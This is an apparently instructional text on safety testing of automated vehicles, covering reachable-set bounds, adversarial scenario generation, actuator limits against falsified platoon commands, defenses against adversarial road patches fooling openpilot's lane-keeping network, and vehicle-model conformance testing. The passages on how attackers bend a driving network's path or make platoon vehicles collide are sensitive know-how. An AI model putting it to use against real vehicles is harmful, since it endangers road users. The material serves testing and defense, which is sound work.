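Hildebrandt and colleagues tested two driving systems in two simulators and reported a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes found. Such a correlation is most useful when the test suites are the same size, because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of crashes found.

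PhysCov suits tests with obstacles better than tests with image perturbations. A car at 40 km/h covers about 11 m in a second, but DeepManeuver's search began 28 m before the billboard. At that distance, a one-second reachable set would leave out a billboard that was already changing the car's steering. A tester who uses PhysCov for such tests would have to record the camera's view separately.

### Shrinking the space that is left

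A varied set of tests may still be easy. Klischat's dissertation, *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), makes scenarios harder by changing them until the ego vehicle has little room left. It measures difficulty using the ego vehicle's reachable set, restricted to movements that avoid collisions.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s in a lane with no room to swerve and can brake at 8 m/s². If it either brakes or holds its speed, it will have travelled between 14 m and 30 m after two seconds, a range of 16 m. A stationary obstacle 22 m ahead cuts the range to 8 m, and one 15 m ahead cuts it to 1 m, so the car has to brake almost fully and almost at once. With the obstacle at 13 m, the range is empty and every planner crashes. A useful search moves the obstacle towards 14 m but keeps it beyond that distance.

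This calculation doesn't involve any particular planner, so a tester can reuse the resulting scenarios for different systems. Klischat finds the scenarios by combining convex optimisation with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidates and keep the best. The search must recalculate the reachable set for each candidate, and Klischat speeds this up by working out in advance which states lead to which others. The method can also build scenarios without recorded traffic, using maps from OpenStreetMap and cars from a traffic simulator.

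The remaining area is an imperfect measure of difficulty. A car in a queue has little room, but only needs to brake gently. The calculated set is also an over-approximation, so a small remaining area might contain only states the car can't reach. Before calling a scenario solvable, a tester should find at least one drivable path through it.

A scenario that is hard for every planner may miss a weakness of one particular planner. To find such weaknesses, Klischat starts from an abstract description of a scenario and calculates the reachable sets of all road users that fit it. A tree search then searches these sets for paths that make a given planner fail.

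### Separating faults from unavoidable crashes

An unrestricted adversarial search tends to find crashes that no controller could prevent, because they are the easiest to produce. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a very slow car that cuts in front of a fast one.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a car pulls in ahead at a steady 5 m/s. The ego vehicle must lose 15 m/s before the gap closes. In the model Chou and colleagues use, it can physically brake at up to 7.9 m/s², but its cruise control is limited to 2.9 m/s² for comfort. Without any reaction delay, it needs a gap of 14 m with full braking or 38 m with comfortable braking.

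| Gap when the slow car pulls in | Could braking prevent the crash? | Likely cause of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | No | The scenario |
| 25 m | Only above the comfort limit | The comfort limit |
| 45 m | Yes, within the comfort limit | The controller |

If the gap is 10 m, a perfect controller and a broken one both crash, so a developer can't learn from the crash alone which is better or what to repair. The developer can still compare impact speeds, since full braking reduces the speed from 15 to about 8 m/s. A tester who keeps such scenarios should therefore score the severity of the crash. An unavoidable crash may also point to an earlier mistake, such as driving too fast for the traffic.

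To find starting states where safety is difficult but possible, Chou and colleagues compute a controlled invariant set. From every state in this set, some permitted command keeps the car inside the set at the next step, whatever the other car or the road does within stated bounds. A suitable controller can therefore keep the car safe indefinitely. In symbols, for every state x in the set S there is a command u such that

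F(x, u, d) is in S for every permitted disturbance d

where F is the vehicle model. For cruise control, d is the acceleration of the car ahead. For lane keeping, it comes from the curvature of the road.

Chou and colleagues take starting states from the edge of this set, where the car has the least room for error. They choose values for all but one of the state variables, then set the last so that the state lies on the edge. For a car following another, this could mean fixing both speeds and choosing the smallest gap from which the car can still stay safe.

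Adversarial tests also need a harmful disturbance. One method works backwards from the unsafe states to find states from which the disturbance can force a failure, however the controller responds. The same calculation gives the disturbance to use in those states. In other states, simpler rules push the car towards the unsafe ones, for example by making the car ahead brake as hard as the model allows.

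With that braking rule, the shares of runs that ended in a crash were:

| Cruise controller | Starts inside the set | Starts at its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, weakest response | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional, strongest response | 15% | 13% |
| Predictive, planning 0.2 seconds ahead | 22% | 17% |
| Predictive, planning 2 seconds ahead | 14% | 13% |

The proportional controllers brake in proportion to how far the speed exceeds its target, while the predictive controllers plan a sequence of commands. According to the model, another controller with the same comfort limits could have prevented all of these crashes, so the crashes are evidence of real faults. But Chou and colleagues had not tuned the controllers properly, so the table doesn't show which type is best.

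Starting at the edge did not make crashes more frequent here. Chou and colleagues explain that a car starting further inside often has more room, speeds up, and reaches the slow car too fast. Edge states usually caused more failures when the car ahead was speeding up, because any failure then had to come early. Testers should therefore use both kinds of starting state.

The set is also only as realistic as the limits used to compute it. In the cruise-control model, the car ahead never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², so an emergency stop could make a supposedly avoidable crash unavoidable. The lane-keeping model lets the front wheels jump to almost 15° at 20 m/s. The front tyres would then produce a sideways force of about 22,000 newtons, one and a half times the car's weight, which is more than real tyres can produce. Some states in the computed set may therefore be impossible to recover from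 in a real car, especially one with a steering-rate limit.

Chou and colleagues also connected an early version of openpilot's code to these models and found cases where the simulated car left its lane. They warn that the simple models may not reflect how the software performs in a real car.

### Tightening limits until a crash is out of reach

A controlled invariant set can also protect the car. Chou and colleagues describe a supervisor that lets a command through if it will keep the car inside the set, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The supervisor rarely intervenes, but it needs the car's correct position. If the car has only one camera and a patch on the road distorts the position estimate, the supervisor may receive the same false position as the controller.

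Actuator limits do not depend on any sensor. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) calculate which states an attacker could reach by sending any commands, given the actuators' limits. If those states include a crash, they look for tighter limits that exclude it.

Suppose a car should keep a fixed distance from the car ahead, and at each step a trusted controller removes a tenth of any error. An attacker can add up to 10 cm of error per step. The error can never exceed 1 m, because at that point the controller removes as much per step as the attacker can add. If an error of 60 cm means a crash, limiting the attacker to less than 6 cm per step prevents a crash, whatever sequence of commands the attacker chooses.

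A group of vehicles has several distances and speeds that affect each other. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues over-approximate its reachable set with an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse extended to more dimensions:

V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ m

Here x lists how far each distance and speed is from its normal value, the matrix P sets the shape of the ellipsoid, and m is the number of control inputs. V measures how far the whole system is from normal. The method looks for a P such that, for every permitted command,

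V(next) ≤ a·V(now) + (1 − a)·m

with a between 0 and 1. If m is 1 and a is 0.9, V can rise from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19 and 0.271, but never above 1. A system that starts in its normal state therefore stays inside the ellipsoid forever.

The method sets the new limits as loose as possible while keeping the ellipsoid out of the dangerous states. Ideally, the ellipsoid just touches the boundary of those states. The new limits can't exceed what the actuators can physically do.

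Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues apply this to a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate automatically. Three vehicles travel at 60 km/h with gaps of only 1 m. Each uses a radar- or lidar-based controller to keep its distance, and adds a second acceleration command based on radio messages, which the attacker falsifies. The original limits allow this second command to reach 0.9 to 1.1 m/s², depending on the vehicle, and the attack makes the gaps repeatedly grow and shrink until the two rear vehicles collide. With the redesigned limits of about 0.17 to 0.22 m/s², the same attack no longer causes a crash.

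*DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues) extends the example to four vehicles travelling at 30 m/s with gaps of 2 m. The attacker controls the extra commands to the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide.

| Limit on the extra command | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | The front vehicle brakes, the rear one accelerates, and the middle two collide within 2 seconds |
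| 2.3 m/s² | The same attack fails, but a computed sequence causes a crash after 8 seconds |
| 1.58 m/s² | The ellipsoid contains no crash, so no sequence can cause one in the model |

In the computed sequence, the rear vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, which causes a growing oscillation in the platoon. A tester who had tried only the obvious attack would have wrongly declared 2.3 m/s² safe. The 1.58 m/s² limit may be stricter than necessary, because the ellipsoid also contains states that the platoon can't reach. The loosest safe limit lies between these two values.

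The guarantee covers false radio messages but not false distance measurements, because each vehicle's own distance controller must keep working to return the platoon to normal. A platoon operator may also be unable to protect every vehicle, so *Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) combines redesigning the limits with choosing which vehicles to defend.

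The method can't protect a car from a misleading road patch in the same way. If lane keeping relies on a single camera and the patch misleads it, no trusted controller steers the car back. Any steering limit above zero then lets the car leave its lane eventually, and a tighter limit only delays this.

### When tighter limits block necessary movements

Tighter limits also restrict the legitimate controller. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues found that the three-vehicle platoon took longer under them to settle at its intended speed and spacing. At 0.17 m/s², the extra command on its own would take about 16 seconds to change a vehicle's speed by 10 km/h, compared with 2.5 seconds at 1.1 m/s². Giraldo and colleagues accept that some systems can't tolerate such a slow response.

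A limit can even prevent the system from reaching a state it needs. *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018), a follow-up to the work of Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, therefore also requires the reachable set to include the states needed for operation, in addition to excluding the dangerous ones. For a platoon, the operator might require that the vehicles can widen their gaps to 5 m but cannot close them to zero.

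An over-approximation of the reachable set can prove that a crash is impossible, but it can't prove that the platoon can open a 5 m gap. For that, the operator also needs a sequence of permitted commands that opens the gap.

In traffic, fixed limits may be unable to prevent dangerous movements while still allowing necessary ones. A car may have to swerve 3 m to the left to avoid a child, but on another day the same swerve may take it into a lorry. A limit that prevents the second swerve also prevents the first, because the danger comes from the surroundings.

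One alternative is to tighten the limits only near danger. *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Actuation Limits on Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis that scores limits for a simulated ship autopilot, provides some evidence for this. Loose limits preserved performance but did little to restrain an attacker. Very tight limits scored poorly on both performance and resistance to attack, because they interfered with behaviour the ship needed. Schemes that restricted the ship only in high-risk states scored high overall.

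Giraldo and colleagues suggest adaptive limits too, but point out that attackers could target the software that changes the limits. Limits that depend on the distance to danger also need trustworthy sensors, unlike fixed limits. If a car's camera is deceived, radar could still justify a tighter limit near a lorry, but it would not show where the lane is.

### Filtering commands

A fixed limit trims every command above a threshold, however brief. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2021) replaces this limit with a filter whose output also depends on earlier commands. A filter can treat slow and fast changes differently, so it could weaken dangerous patterns and leave others almost unchanged. For example, an engineer might try to weaken commands at the frequency that makes the gaps in the four-vehicle platoon oscillate.

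The design again uses an ellipsoid, and the method searches for a filter that keeps the ellipsoid inside the safe states while limiting how much the filter may change a command at any frequency. A tighter limit preserves more of the controller's normal behaviour but makes a safe filter harder to find.

Escudero and colleagues demonstrate the method on an abstract system with two actuators rather than on a vehicle. Without the filter, the ellipsoid extends beyond the safe states, so they conclude that an attack is feasible. But by their published numbers, the input raises each actuator's state by at most 200 units per second, while the state decays at 150 times its own value per second. An attacker therefore can't push it above about 1.3, well below the safe limit of 8. Unless the numbers contain a misprint, the system was already safe without the filter, and the ellipsoid included unsafe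 states only because it over-approximates the reachable set.

The filter's effect in this example also barely depends on frequency. With the published coefficients, it passes about 46% of each command, whether the command changes slowly or quickly. A fixed limit would leave small commands unchanged, while this filter more than halves them. The general idea may still be useful, but the example does not show that filtering reduces performance less than a fixed limit does.

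A filter would also work poorly against the perturbations that move a car furthest. A road patch can cause a small steering error in one direction for several seconds, and a filter that receives only the steering command can't distinguish this from the steering needed for a gentle bend. Escudero and colleagues propose, as future work, feeding securely measured states back to the filter, which might help if the car had a trustworthy measurement of its position in the lane.

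### Steering more cautiously when the camera is unsure

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) use information from the network itself in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. They noticed that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply as the car approaches a dirty road patch. Openpilot then relies more on the network's predicted path, but the patch bends that path too.

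When confidence falls below a threshold, their version of openpilot changes how it plans and steers:

1. It estimates how uncertain each point of the lane lines is. Part of the estimate comes from running the network 20 times with different random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.
2. It moves each lane line inwards by the estimated uncertainty, which leaves a narrower area to drive in.
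3. It plans a path that gives more weight to the less uncertain line and less to openpilot's original path.
4. It can reuse the most confident result from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds.
5. It brakes, and the steering controller tries to stay away from the narrowed lines.

Jiao and colleagues tested this in the LGSVL simulator, with patches computed by the method of Sato and colleagues. They varied where the patch lay and how much of it the attack could alter. The original openpilot strayed 0.8 to 1.2 m from its normal path, and the modified version strayed 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch.

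On recorded highway images, with a bicycle model calculating the car's motion, the deviation fell by about 67% from more than 1.5 m. The recording fixed the car's speed, so this improvement did not come from braking. The simulator results include braking but don't show how much it contributed.

A centred car with a remaining deviation of 0.4 m would stay inside a highway lane but cross the line on a narrow local road, according to Sato and colleagues' thresholds.

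Unlike fixed limits and filters, the controller also has the weakness of reacting only if the network's confidence drops. The patches came from a method designed to fool ordinary openpilot, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search for a patch that bends the path while keeping the confidence high. The stored frames would help only briefly against a long patch, because after 0.35 seconds all seven could show it. Harmless causes such as worn lane markings can also lower the confidence, so the car may sometimes brake unnecessarily.

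For lane keeping, the uncertainty-aware controller is still more promising, because it can reduce a sustained error without restricting steering in ordinary driving. A filter offers a guarantee against any sequence of commands, but only if the vehicle model is accurate and something trustworthy returns the vehicle to normal. Filtering is therefore better suited to platoons with working distance sensors. A fair test of the uncertainty-aware controller would compute new patches with the defence switched on, using a search that also rewards high confidence.

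## Checking whether a bound can be trusted

A bound on a car's movement is only as reliable as its vehicle model and parameters, and model errors can be larger than the movement under test. *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues, 2026) compared the kinematic bicycle model with a real Nissan Leaf. In a hard bend, the model's five-second predictions were off to the side by an average of 2.9 m, most of a lane's width.

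### What the kinematic bicycle model leaves out

Tyre slip matters most at high speed. In most cars the front tyres slip more than the rear ones, which causes the gentler turn that engineers call understeer. Schürmann, Heß and colleagues, in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, use a correction of the same form as openpilot's slip factor:

dθ/dt = v·δ / ( L·(1 + (v/v_ch)²) )

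The characteristic speed v_ch is the speed at which the car turns half as sharply as the kinematic model predicts. It depends on the car's weight distribution and the stiffness of its tyres.

Aertssen and colleagues' values for the Leaf give a v_ch of about 21 m/s (75 km/h). At 29 m/s, which is well above the speeds they tested, the Leaf would turn only a third as sharply as the kinematic model predicts. If the highway car in the cubic calculation had the same v_ch, it would need at least 1.1 seconds to reach the lane line, so the cubic bound of 0.81 seconds would still hold, but with a wide margin.

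The kinematic model also has no delays. A constant steering delay postpones the error and the correction equally, so it doesn't make a perturbation less harmful. A controller that ignores the delay may also overshoot when it steers back. The test vehicle in *Drifting in the Future* took 280 milliseconds on average to deliver the commanded engine torque, twice its steering delay. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 140 milliseconds in the hydraulic unit of a car brake. A car at 29 m/s travels 4 m in that time, so a test in which the ego vehicle escapes by braking at the last moment has to include the delay.

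Passengers and cargo shift the centre of gravity and change the load on each tyre, which changes v_ch. Slopes change how hard the car can turn or brake. On a road that tilts sideways by 5%, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to the car's maximum acceleration down the tilt and subtracts the same amount up the tilt. Driving down a 5% hill reduces the maximum braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s².

### Errors measured on real cars

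Aertssen and colleagues drove the Leaf around a circle with a radius of about 23 m at three speeds. Every tenth of a second, they started each model from the car's measured state, gave it the real steering and speed changes, and compared the predicted path with the real one over the next five seconds. In the table, a positive number means the predicted path turned too sharply, and a negative number means it didn't turn sharply enough.

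| Lateral acceleration | Approximate speed | Kinematic model | Model with simple tyre slip | Model with detailed tyre slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 21 km/h | 0.38 m | 0.01 m | 0.00 m |
| 4 m/s² | 35 km/h | 1.20 m | −0.30 m | −0.33 m |
| 6 m/s² | 42 km/h | 2.88 m | −0.46 m | −0.67 m |

The kinematic model is the least accurate, but it overestimates how sharply the car can turn, which is safe for an upper bound. The two slip models are closer to the real car, but at 4 and 6 m/s² the car turned more sharply than they predicted. A tester who used either of them without a margin could therefore rule out a position that the car can reach.

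Most perturbation bounds cover about one second rather than five, and the errors are much smaller over that time. Speed and lateral acceleration rose together on the circle, so their effects can't be separated using the table. Other road tests suggest that lateral acceleration is a major cause of the errors. In *Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (2024), the error at the end of a predicted path increased strongly with lateral acceleration, while braking and accelerating had much less effect.

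*Model Validity in Observers* found that errors rise with lateral acceleration even in models with four separate wheels and detailed tyres. In the Leaf tests, the detailed slip model did worse than the simple one at 6 m/s². Aertssen and colleagues attribute this partly to the detailed model's tyre data, which came from a test rig where the grip may have differed from that on the road.

Small parameter errors matter too. Aertssen and colleagues had to correct the Leaf's steering-wheel readings by 2.7° to match its behaviour on straight roads. Without this correction, the kinematic model's predicted position would drift 20 cm sideways in one second at 20 m/s.

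### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether a real car's recorded movements stay inside the reachable set that a model predicts. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, define the goal as

Reach_t(car, u) ⊆ Reach_t(model, u)

for every time t and every permitted sequence of inputs u, such as steering and braking commands. If this holds and the model's set doesn't touch a parked lorry, the car can't touch it either.

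Nobody can compute the real car's reachable set, so the tester drives the car and records where it goes. A single position outside the model's set refutes the model. If every recorded position falls inside, the tester can be more confident in the model but hasn't proved it correct. Roehm and colleagues also allow for measurement error. If the position sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, a point recorded 3 cm outside the set does not refute the model, because the car may have been inside.

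When a model fails, engineers can add uncertainty instead of making the model more complicated. They write the car's motion as

dx/dt = f(x, u) + e, with e in E

where f is the original model, e is an unknown disturbance and E is the set of values it may take. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, find a suitable E as follows:

1. Start with no disturbance and compute the reachable set.
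2. Look for a recorded position outside it.
3. Enlarge E in the direction of that position.
4. Compute the set again, and repeat until it contains every recording.

The disturbance a simple model needs can show which of its omissions matters. In *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, Althoff and Dolan compared a bicycle model with six state variables to a detailed simulation of a BMW 320i with 28, using manoeuvres close to the limit of the tyres. When the simple model allowed any friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1, the only disturbance it needed was up to 1 m/s² of extra deceleration, because a car slows down when its tyres slide sideways. With friction fixed at 0.9, it also needed a disturbance in the direction of travel.

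### A test with a Volkswagen Passat

Rausch and Oehlerking applied their method to recordings of an automated Volkswagen Passat. The car drove a single lane change, a double lane change, a fast double lane change and a slalom, each five times, at 10 m/s with lateral acceleration of up to 2 m/s². One model eventually contained all 20 runs, and its reachable set was never more than 31 cm wide or 40 cm long.

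They then built the model from three manoeuvres and tested it on the fourth. It passed when the manoeuvre left out was the single or the ordinary double lane change, but failed when it was the fast double lane change or the slalom. The model built from gentler driving was not accurate enough for sharper driving. The highway car in the cubic calculation reaches 29 m/s and 6.7 m/s², so these 20 runs would provide little evidence about it.

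The Passat also had a working controller that kept steering it back to its path, whereas an adversarial test depends on how the car responds to wrong steering commands. Schürmann and colleagues came closer to measuring that response with five recorded lane changes, because their model takes the requested steering as its input. The model matched the recordings only with an added disturbance of up to 0.5° at the road wheels in either direction. Openpilot's 2019 software takes a third of a second to turn the wheels that far. For a car with the Leaf's v_ch driving at 25 m/s, a steady error of 0.5° adds 41 cm of sideways movement in one second. A bound with that much uncertainty may be too wide to rule out a lane departure.

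Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how many recordings a tester needs. If their method adjusts d sizes of the uncertainty set to fit n independent recordings, the average probability that the model will also contain a new recording is at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

When three sizes are fitted to 20 recordings, the guaranteed probability that the bound covers a new recording is 86%. Reaching 99% takes 299 recordings. This guarantee does not apply to the Passat model, because its 20 runs repeat four manoeuvres and a different method produced its set. The guarantee also requires the recordings to come from the same mix of situations as later use. A perturbation causes movements that are rare in ordinary driving, so the tester should record the car on a closed track while it steers at its maximum rate.

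Deciding when to stop testing takes judgement. In a further study, Rausch and Oehlerking compared their model with a detailed simulation and searched for swerves for which the model would fail. After 500 tests without a failure, they estimated the probability that another random test would fail as 50%, 1% or 0%, depending on how much they assumed one test reveals about similar ones.

### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

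As in the example of the car passing a parked lorry, a test can report an impossible crash if the bound is too wide and miss a possible one if it is too narrow.

In a search for faults, a bound that is too wide is usually a bigger problem than one that is too narrow. The search tends toward the most extreme movements the bound allows, so a wide bound fills the results with failures that are physically impossible, and developers may spend weeks fixing them. A narrow bound makes the search miss some faults, but a fault search is never guaranteed to find them all.

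When claiming safety, a bound that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because a single reachable crash outside the bound makes the claim false. An overly wide bound only makes a true claim harder to prove. A tester can search within a wide bound and then repeat each failure with the lowest plausible grip and steering speed. If the failure still occurs, it doesn't depend on the bound being too wide.

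The same model can have both errors. The kinematic bicycle model lets the vehicle turn too sharply, but it also leaves out the deceleration that Althoff and Dolan had to add. Its set of reachable positions can therefore be too wide and still miss positions further back along the road.

Conformance tests detect only sets that are too small, because a model that allows every movement passes every test. To judge whether a set is too large, the tester can compare it with the spread of the recordings. The Passat's recorded positions at any one moment differed by at most 12 cm sideways, so most of the 31 cm came from the model and the method rather than from variation between runs.

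### Common mistakes

The first row of this table uses the Leaf's dimensions. The numbers in the other rows refer to openpilot's 2019 limit of 0.25° per control step, with five control steps per camera frame.

| Mistake | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Using the steering-wheel angle as the road-wheel angle | Bound about 17 times too wide | At a steering-wheel angle of 17.3°, the slow-moving car drives a circle of 9 m radius instead of 155 m |
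| Applying the control-step limit once per frame | Bound too narrow, at 5° per second instead of 25° | The steering wheel never turns more than 0.25° between frames |
| Applying the frame limit at every control step | Bound too wide, at 125° per second | The steering wheel turns by up to 6.25° between frames |
| Treating comfort limits as physical ones | Bound too narrow | Lateral acceleration levels off at a low value, such as 1 m/s², however hard the network steers |
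| Using limits from an old software version | Bound too wide or too narrow | The version in the test differs from the one in the car, or the car's own logs break the limit |
| Relying on a perturbation that works in only one simulator | Risk overstated | Success collapses in a second simulator, or after a small change in lighting or starting position |

A tester can catch both mistakes about time steps by dividing the recorded change in steering angle by the elapsed time in seconds. This rate should stay the same when the simulator's time step changes.

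A software update can invalidate a bound. In their brake study, Lützow and colleagues point out that after a change there is no statistical guarantee until engineers have collected enough new measurements. Until then, they suggest enlarging the uncertainty by a margin based on experience. This margin is a judgement, so a tester should not report the old probability alongside it.

If a perturbation works in only one simulator, either the images or the vehicle physics may be responsible. To find out which, the tester can replay the recorded steering commands in a second vehicle model. If the car still leaves its lane, the physics is probably sound and the images need checking, for example by placing a printed copy of the perturbation in front of a real camera. Even the real-car trials of the dirty road patch tested the steering and the camera separately, so they could not show how the two interact.

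### Reviewing a test report

Suppose a tester submits this summary:

> A roadside billboard caused our car to leave its lane. At 25 m/s, the car moved 0.9 m sideways within 0.7 seconds. We limited steering wheel movement to 1.25° per step and used a kinematic bicycle model. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, so the risk on motorways is high.

The reviewer first checks whether the movement is possible. The summary doesn't give the wheelbase, the steering ratio or the length of a step, so the reviewer asks for them and learns that they are 2.7 m, 15 and 50 milliseconds. With these values, the cubic formula allows at most 0.38 m in 0.7 seconds for a car that starts out straight, which is less than half the reported movement.

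The reviewer next asks for the steering log. The steering wheel reached 41° after 0.7 seconds, although the stated limit allows only 17.5° in that time. The simulator had applied the 1.25° limit at every 10-millisecond control step. In the kinematic model, 41° at this speed gives a lateral acceleration of 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road, so the test had no grip limit either.

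Before judging the risk, the reviewer needs the report to state:

- the car's wheelbase, steering ratio, load and speed, and its position and heading at the start
- every limit with its unit, time step and source, the angle it refers to, and the software version
- the vehicle model, and the speeds and lateral accelerations at which someone has compared it with a real car
- the number and type of recordings in that comparison, including any that the model had not been fitted to
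- how long the perturbation lasted, with the commanded and actuated steering throughout
- results from the same runs without the perturbation
- the lateral deviation and the distance to the lane edge or nearest obstacle
- any test in a second simulator, with a real camera or on a real car
- whether the claim is that a failure can happen or that it can't, and whether uncertain limits were set high or low to match

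The tester corrects the time step, adds a grip limit and repeats the test. The car now leaves its lane in 3 of 20 runs with the billboard and in 1 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tester can still report that the billboard changes the network's steering commands, but needs more runs before claiming that it makes the car leave its lane.
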